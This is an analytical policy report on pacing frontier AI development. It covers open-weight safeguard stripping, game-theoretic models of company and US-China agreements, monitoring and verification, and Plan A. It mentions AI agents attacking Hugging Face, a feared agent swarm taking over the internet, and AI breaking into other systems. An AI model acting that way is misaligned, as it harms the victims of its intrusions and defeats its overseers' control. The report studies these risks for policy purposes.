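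China has its own organizations that test AI models for safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, invites companies to register for safety assessments. Late in 2025, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Concordia AI tests frontier models independently. In May 2026 it reported better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

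### How open weights limit a rival's safeguards

A developer that keeps its model closed can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and ban them. These measures lose much of their value once criminals can download a comparable model and strip out its safeguards. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, research from May 2026 shows that people can do this quickly and easily.

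An invented example shows how much the lag between closed and open models matters. Suppose criminals with an unprotected model could carry out 100 serious attacks a month. The safeguards on a closed model stop 90 percent of them, and its developer could stop 99 percent by spending more. When a comparable open model appears, the criminals switch to it.

| Months until a comparable open model | Attacks prevented in the first year | Further attacks prevented by the better safeguards |
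|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 36 |
| 6 | 540 | 54 |
| 8 | 720 | 72 |
| None appears | 1,080 | 108 |

With a six-month lag, the better safeguards prevent half as many attacks in the first year as they would without an open rival, and none after that. They cost the developer the same with or without the rival. If they also irritate honest customers, who can switch to the open model too, a commercial developer has little reason to pay for them.

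The developer could instead keep a finished model to itself for three months. Suppose it finishes the model in January and followers are on course to publish a comparable one in July. They would still publish in July if they relied on their own research, but in October if they could start only after seeing or copying the released product. The actual delay would probably be between zero and three months, since followers learn from a leader in several ways.

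The example is too pessimistic in some respects. An enormous model needs expensive hardware, so many criminals couldn't run one even if the weights were free. A follower that matches an older model on average may still be worse at the most dangerous tasks. Most importantly, safeguards that work for only six months can have a lasting effect, because defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses that the new model finds. If defenders halve the number of possible attacks before the open model arrives, criminals can carry out 50 a month instead of 100 from then on.

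Like OpenAI's reasoning about careless rivals, the argument applies to misuse and not to a developer's loss of control over its own model.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let people outside the company study a model and find its faults. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own machines, but it needs a closed developer's cooperation to test a model without its filters. According to TC260's framework, the safety rules of closed models are opaque, and outsiders can hardly check them. It also describes the risk of open models, which is that users can weaken or remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

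Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because the more restricted American models had proved less useful. A hospital or government that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or shuts down. Semafor's *Chinese Open Weight Models Reignite AI Safety Debate* cites Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that safety depends less on who made a model than on who owns and runs the server. This is a good answer to worries about data reaching China, but it doesn't address the risk of criminals running models on their own servers.

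These benefits are strongest for models that many people already have, and the danger is greatest when a developer first publishes a new ability. A staged release, in which defenders get the model some weeks before the public gets the weights, might therefore keep most of the benefits.

Beijing hasn't settled its position on open-weight models. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects the government may set different rules for different levels of risk. Draft export controls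 had appeared by late October, though Wagner and Lindblad doubt they mean the end of open weights. The ministry seems mainly to want to keep Chinese technology out of foreign hands, but a limit on downloads would also make safeguards elsewhere last longer.

### Chips, the state and domestic rivals

Nearly every AI researcher Lawfare's contributors met in China complained of having too little computing power. The shortage may slow the most dangerous research, but it also leaves developers with fewer chips to split among safety tests, training and paying customers. No good public figures show how Chinese developers divide them.

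Scarce chips also encourage open weights. According to Scientific American, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, but it still planned to publish the weights ten days after the launch. Other companies could then run the model on their own hardware, spreading Moonshot's technology without using its chips. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* credits government support with a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open models, so chip scarcity is only part of the explanation.

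State oversight is the best-supported explanation for Chinese developers' safety measures. The delays of 2023 show that the government can hold up products, and most companies' new precautions followed official warnings about loss of control. Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct consequence of this change in attitude. Foreign law may also have influenced the policy. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it uses the EU's term "systemic risk".

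The role of domestic competition is the least clear. Liu writes that companies had long competed mainly to make models smarter, which would explain why they published so few safety tests. But in 2026, several rivals adopted precautions within a few months of each other. They may have copied one another, or reacted separately to the regulator and to that summer's break-ins by American models. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was known by September 10, before TC260 published its new framework but more than a week after Wang's public warning.

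## Agreements among companies to slow down

A company that refuses to slow down alone can still welcome a rule that slows every company. Lawfare quotes a market leader that expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. The company gives up nothing until the others accept this offer, but the offer may well be sincere.

### Why a company won't slow down alone

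In Gan's model, three racing companies each put half their compute into capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. The shared rule that is best for the companies would cut capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and lower the risk to 6 percent.

If only one company slows to that level, its two rivals go from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would bring if it applied to all three companies. Most of this reduction comes from the slow company's own research. In the model, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals didn't slow at all. They slow a little because each now has only one serious competitor for commercial leadership.

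The same formulas give the value of each outcome to a single company. In the table, a value of 1 equals what the company would own at the end without the prize. The values account for delay and for the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything.

| What the companies do | Value to one company |
|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 |
| It slows down alone | 0.38 |
| All three slow down | 1.6 |
| The other two slow down and it keeps racing | 2.2 |
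| The other two slow down and it uses 5% of compute for research | 2.7 |

All three companies would gain a lot from a common rule, but each would lose by slowing down alone, and each would gain most by breaking a rule that the others obey. A small breach would benefit a company more than a large one. A company that secretly raised its research to 5 percent would still finish about three years before the others, with much less danger than if it raced, and it would be harder to catch.

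These numbers come from a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of real risk. The companies in the model choose their research share once and can't react if another company breaks the agreement. Companies can react in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so two of them sometimes limit their pace without government intervention, at least if neither can hide its progress for long.

### The proposals of 2026

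*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter didn't commit any company to slow down.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weaker models of that time. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

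Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training.

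Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

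On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. All five leading American developers thus took part. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems
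- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties, common auditor or prescribed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

| Proposal | Who commits to what | Who checks | Limit on speed |
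|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody; it asks the US government for support | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | None |
| Amodei's second step | Nobody yet | Probably the same evaluators | Yes, but without a figure |
| White House accord | Six companies set up four layers of control | Each company's staff, board and outside auditor | None |

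The companies' September commitments covered only safety controls and access for evaluators. The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, so auditors might compete by being lenient, as New York's emissions testers did.

### Why safety audits may not slow the race

Gan considers what the accord could achieve if its audits made every company devote more compute to safety. If each company raises the safety share of its compute from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but safer research makes the companies more willing to race, so they raise research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers.

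Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the companies had kept their old speed. The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. If a common rule also limited research, the risk would be 4 percent with the same safety share.

The companies in this model can abandon their customers without losing revenue, so their response is probably exaggerated. The drop to 54 percent is also slightly larger than the one a single company achieves by almost stopping its research. But the accord doesn't require a set amount of safety work, and few companies would do five times as much because of an audit. Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work, for instance in catching an AI that has started to break into other systems.

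### What has happened since October

Amodei wrote on November 30 in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but thinks the companies haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The limited access matters for pacing because evaluators would need to be able to find a secret research project.

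Anthropic has also placed small limits on its own pace of development. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

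Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If very dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the older models.

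Outsiders also have trouble confirming that Anthropic has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. In an October 26 filing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The post considers the delay real, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Evaluators with enough access could check both the delay and the 14-day rule, but rivals would have to trust the evaluators' reports before slowing down in return.

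### Safety agreements and cartels

Five companies can make and police an agreement more easily than fifty, because each has fewer rivals to persuade and watch. The same is true of price-fixing, so concentration in the industry makes an agreement to slow down more practical but also gives competition authorities more reason to distrust it. Companies that met to compare training plans would learn a good deal about each other's future products.

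American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn price-fixing and simple agreements to limit output without considering their benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint safety research, or a shared test for dangerous capabilities, would normally fall under this more lenient rule. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Venture members that notify the government also face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit.

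An agreement to develop AI more slowly is legally riskier than joint research, because it delays better products that the companies would otherwise compete to sell. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act doesn't protect most limits on members' research outside a joint venture. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution-control technology. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

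In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement to restrain competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, cheap engineering could endanger the public. AI companies might argue that a shared risk of catastrophe makes their case different, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

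The fear of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation that a court would allow. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which safety cooperation is legal. Regulators could provide guidance quickly, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Lawfare's contributor wants policymakers to protect such cooperation more clearly. An exemption passed by Congress would be safer for the companies than guidance, but riskier for their customers because it might also protect an ordinary cartel. Gan's results support treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but Gan doesn't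 claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Unlike an ordinary cartel, the common rule in Gan's model raises the share of compute that serves customers, from 45 to almost 95 percent, so people could use existing models more while they waited longer for better ones. But the rule maximises the companies' joint value, without counting what customers lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The public might prefer a looser or stricter limit, which is a good reason not to let the companies set it by themselves.

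### Who would gain from pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

Others suspect that safety rules will keep new competitors out. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier essay by Amodei, compares his proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be too expensive for any maker of cheap generics to complete. A post defending Anthropic, archived by The Code, replies that the company tries to write proposals that slow the frontier developers and favour smaller ones. Its example is California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below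 a $500 million threshold.

This answers the worry about start-ups better than the worry about large challengers. A company just behind the leaders would be subject to the rules but wouldn't yet have the leaders' profits. Whether pacing protects the leader depends on how the limit works. If every company cuts its research by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. If the limit applies above a certain level of capability, the leader reaches that level first and the others can catch up while it waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Amodei now prefers limits based on capability, which would disadvantage a leading company more.

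The other common objection is that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained, by contrast, that the plan would preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

In reply, Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter chip controls, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He also thinks the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. But a lead of a few months limits what American companies could achieve on their own. In Gan's three-company model, which leaves China out, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. That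 is about 40 percent of the reduction the companies could achieve with no deadline. Achieving most of the benefit would require a delay of several years, far longer than any measured American lead.

### Promises and legal duties

Companies can make voluntary agreements faster than legislators can pass laws, and can revise the agreements as they learn what works. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore wanted companies to set standards while legislation was still under way. But he wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar point in June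 about an earlier executive order, in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026).

Under Amodei's proposed law, frontier companies would have to assess the risks of each new model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the wait of 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

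The power to block a training run could matter more than fines. In the three-company example, a company that secretly raises its research to 5 percent increases its expected value from 1.6 to 2.7. To remove that gain, a fine would have to take about two fifths of what the company expected to own. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to take more than four fifths. Courts rarely impose penalties on that scale, but a regulator could remove the gain by stopping the research.

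A legal duty doesn't guarantee real compliance. Thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and says Anthropic has written one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. What the law requires also matters. The accord's signatories accept that governments may later turn its four layers into law, but Gan points out that this would make the controls binding without limiting how fast each company develops AI.

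Antitrust law generally allows the companies to lobby together for a legal speed limit, and obeying one wouldn't make them a cartel. They would still need to agree on what the limit should apply to. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He would block a model that crosses a threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but he leaves the threshold values to an agency such as CAISI. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows how pacing would work. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and to choose a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one by then.

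## When an agreement between two AI powers can hold

No court could punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement with the other, so each government would keep one only while doing so served it better than cheating. That would depend on how dangerous it thinks the race is, how much it wants to win, and whether it could catch the other side cheating in time to respond.

### Two versions of the same choice

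In Gan's example, two countries each choose between pausing AI development and racing. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4. The countries expect to share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same ones.

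| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Now suppose both governments think that one country racing alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two racing each other. Their estimate of the risk from one country racing alone rises from 20 percent to 40 percent, and nothing else changes.

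| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Country races | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. A country now prefers to pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. With these payoffs, it has to believe the rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause, so even governments that both want restraint may need inspections to reassure them.

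The switch from one game to the other happens when the risk of racing alone passes 34 percent. The value of winning also matters. At a 20 percent risk, racing alone beats a joint pause if control is worth more than twice as much as survival, and at 40 percent the threshold rises to six times. A government that values control at less than twice survival does best to pause at either level of risk, whatever its rival does.

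Caring about relative power makes an agreement harder to hold. Suppose a government subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. In the second table, subtracting just over one seventh is enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma. If the government subtracts all of it, a joint pause is worth no more than a joint race, so it gains nothing by negotiating a pause.

### Making a secret advance unprofitable

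Gan's agreement game starts from the first table, in which promises alone achieve nothing. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses as agreed or advances in secret. If monitors expose the secret advance in time, the other country resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

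$$e^{-mw}\,(3.2-1.0)\;\le\;2.5-1.0$$

Here $w$ is the response window, the number of months in which the other country can still react, and $m$ is the monthly rate at which monitors would expose a secret programme. The term $e^{-mw}$ is the chance that monitors miss the programme for the whole window. That chance has to be at most 68 percent, so monitors need only a 32 percent chance of exposing the programme in time. With a 12-month window, $m$ would have to be about 0.032 a month.

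Monitoring at rate $m$ lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. A joint pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitors need at least 6.9 months to reach the 32 percent chance of detection that deters cheating. If they have less time, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

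Governments would probably want more protection than the minimum monitoring rate provides, because a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### Why the response window shrinks

A leader has to react before a cheating follower overtakes it, so it has only as long as the follower needs to catch up. Gan sets this catch-up time at 12 months when the pause begins. The capability gap stays the same while both countries comply, but they keep building data centres, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and closes the gap faster. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after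 two years could do so in 5.7. The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement.

| Terms and assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
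| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps an agreement hold because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting. In the example, the pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 cannot catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts.

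In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent the leader could reach by pausing alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7 percent, and the leader couldn't pause alone for that long without losing its lead. But if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader has finished, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

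Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The main example fixes a cheating leader's window at 12 months, although more compute would help a leader cheat faster too. If that window shrinks in the same way, the last possible month is 12.4. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, even though the leader in the game would still finish first after restarting. Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true and public, so no government in the game has to decide how to respond to an ambiguous satellite image.

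The result also depends on how much danger the governments see. Suppose they believe the risks in Gan's simulation, which are 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a three-year pause. A leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume wouldn't deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the threat becomes believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If the governments instead believe a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement brings so little benefit that monitoring stops being worthwhile within days.

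### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification start with chips, partly because frontier AI needs huge computing resources and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could begin with existing methods. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Chips that report their own location could later replace some of these visits.

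Inspectors can count a country's chips without learning what they are used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, but a country could split a large training run among several small data centres or disguise it as ordinary customer use. Restricting the connections between chips might help, because large training runs move more data between chips than customer use does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this restriction harder to fake than other limits on hardware, though it has many drawbacks. As training methods improve, even sites with a few hundred chips may need monitoring.

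Research is harder to check than training because an algorithm can fit in a short document and a few researchers can develop it without a large data centre. Verifying a ban on research would therefore rely heavily on whistleblowers and interviews. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also discusses how hard it is to verify negative claims. For example, a country can open every declared data centre to inspectors and still be unable to prove that it has no hidden one.

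### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A. It recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

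*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains how the United States and China would enforce it. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace existing chips through sales records. The plan estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Those chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other's work with monitoring technology that is one or two years from being ready. China would have a reason to agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

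*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and that there is around a 20 percent chance that some secret project overtakes the agreement. The plan's authors put the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50 percent. These are judgements, but they come from people who support the plan. Arms treaties offer some support for the last estimate. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

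A breakdown of Plan A would be especially dangerous because the plan lets compute keep growing. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The paper uses Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

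Gan's time limit might still arrive later during Plan A's pause than in the main example, because the plan slows the growth of compute after 2033. If compute grows about tenfold over the five-year pause, Gan's equations give a limit of roughly four to five years. But this estimate assumes that China stays well behind in compute, whereas Plan A would narrow the gap.

Forethought leans towards pausing the construction of chips and chip factories first, and improving AI slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the window wouldn't shrink if compute stopped growing. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and more compute would let developers use less efficient methods that are easier to check, such as models that reason in readable text.

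### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a country close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try to dominate AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

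Nuclear deterrence relies on an attack being unmistakable, but a training run gives no such signal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Tests of its abilities are also often wrong. A government might attack too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or wait for certainty and act too late.

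Sabotage may also merely delay the target, which can keep copies of its models, spread its training over many sites or move it underground. Hacking is the method least likely to start a war, but the damage it does is the easiest to repair. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China could lead to nuclear war, so the target has reason to doubt that its rival would do it.

Plan A tries to make the threat more believable by having both countries agree on it in advance. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted permission, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending permission and destroy the cheating country's data centres.

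Forethought doubts that this would work, because a few days' delay in detecting the cheating or destroying the chips could be fatal. It worries most about whether a government would go through with the destruction. If the United States cheated, China could either have both countries' data centres destroyed or join a race in which both kept them. Destroying them would also weaken China relative to the United States. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States if both kept their data centres, but only a tenth as much if just the protected reserves survived. Similarly, the threat to resume development in Gan's game is credible only if the country making it would rather carry it out than do nothing.

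### Agreeing or staying ahead

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: the other country might win, the competition might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of AI. Fear of war could grow even if neither side gained a decisive advantage. If a government believed a rival's AI would soon be able to find its own nuclear submarines, it might be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

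The main argument for keeping a lead is that the winner's values matter. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably produce a single global dictator, and it worries that Plan A would make this more likely by sharing algorithms and narrowing the gap in compute. It still expects the plan to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship. Another argument is that a lead doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty, although the leader must still use it well.

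An invented example shows how these concerns trade off. Suppose the United States would win a race 80 percent of the time if it kept its lead. Suppose also that an agreement has a 50 percent chance of lasting until AI is safe. If it lasts, the risk of catastrophe is a quarter of what it would be in a race, and neither country loses. If it fails, the countries race with even odds of winning. In the table, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1.

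| Risk of catastrophe in a race | How bad a Chinese win would be | Expected loss from keeping the lead | Expected loss from an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Half as bad as a catastrophe | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 40% | As bad as a catastrophe | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 10% | Half as bad as a catastrophe | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10% | As bad as a catastrophe | 0.28 | 0.29 |

When the risk is high, the agreement is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be at least as bad as a catastrophe. When the risk is low, the agreement and keeping the lead are nearly equal, and a small change in the odds could make either one the better choice. If a failed agreement led to a faster and more dangerous race, as Forethought fears, keeping the lead would look better in every row.

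Inspections have a drawback that neither this example nor Gan's game includes. Political scientists have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes a country's weaknesses. An inspector who learns how an AI model works could take that knowledge home. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that if companies published all their training code and algorithms, secret projects could use about 38 percent of the total progress in AI, and outsiders would get 90 percent of the information relevant to safety. If auditors worked in isolation and could report almost nothing, the share available to secret projects would fall to 7 percent, but outsiders would learn essentially nothing.

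Chip tracking has also drawn objections about surveillance. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, several critics called Plan A a "global panopticon". This seems exaggerated while frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips that mostly sit in large data centres. The objection would be stronger if a university's computers could train a dangerous model, and Alexander accepts that enforcing an agreement might then require authoritarian measures.

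Other countries matter little at first, because hardly any could build frontier AI without American or Chinese chips. Under Plan A, however, they would own about 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040. They would then need to join the agreement, and the threat to destroy data centres would become more complicated. If only China could reach some of the data centres in Europe, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

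### Whether near-parity helps

A close race gives both countries a reason to negotiate, since neither can be confident of winning, but it also leaves less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in the main example. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin an agreement.

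If the two countries are level in capability as well, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country needs a 12-month lead to win, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, the agreement can never start.

An agreement is easier to sustain when both powers have equal prospects in an open race than when the leader is favoured. If the leader expects 55 percent of control in an open race instead of 50, the follower has less to gain from preserving the existing balance and is more tempted to cheat. The last month in which an agreement is possible falls from 18.9 at 50 percent to 10.8 at 55 percent and 2.9 at 60 percent.

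American chip controls could therefore both help and hinder an agreement. They keep China's research slow, which gives the United States longer to respond if China cheats. But if the controls also convince Chinese leaders that China would lose an open race, an agreement that preserves the American advantage offers them less. Plan A offers China nearly equal compute, which should make China more willing to join but would leave each country less time to catch the other cheating.

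## What the United States and China have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first met for talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. The United States said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The Biden administration never held a second round.

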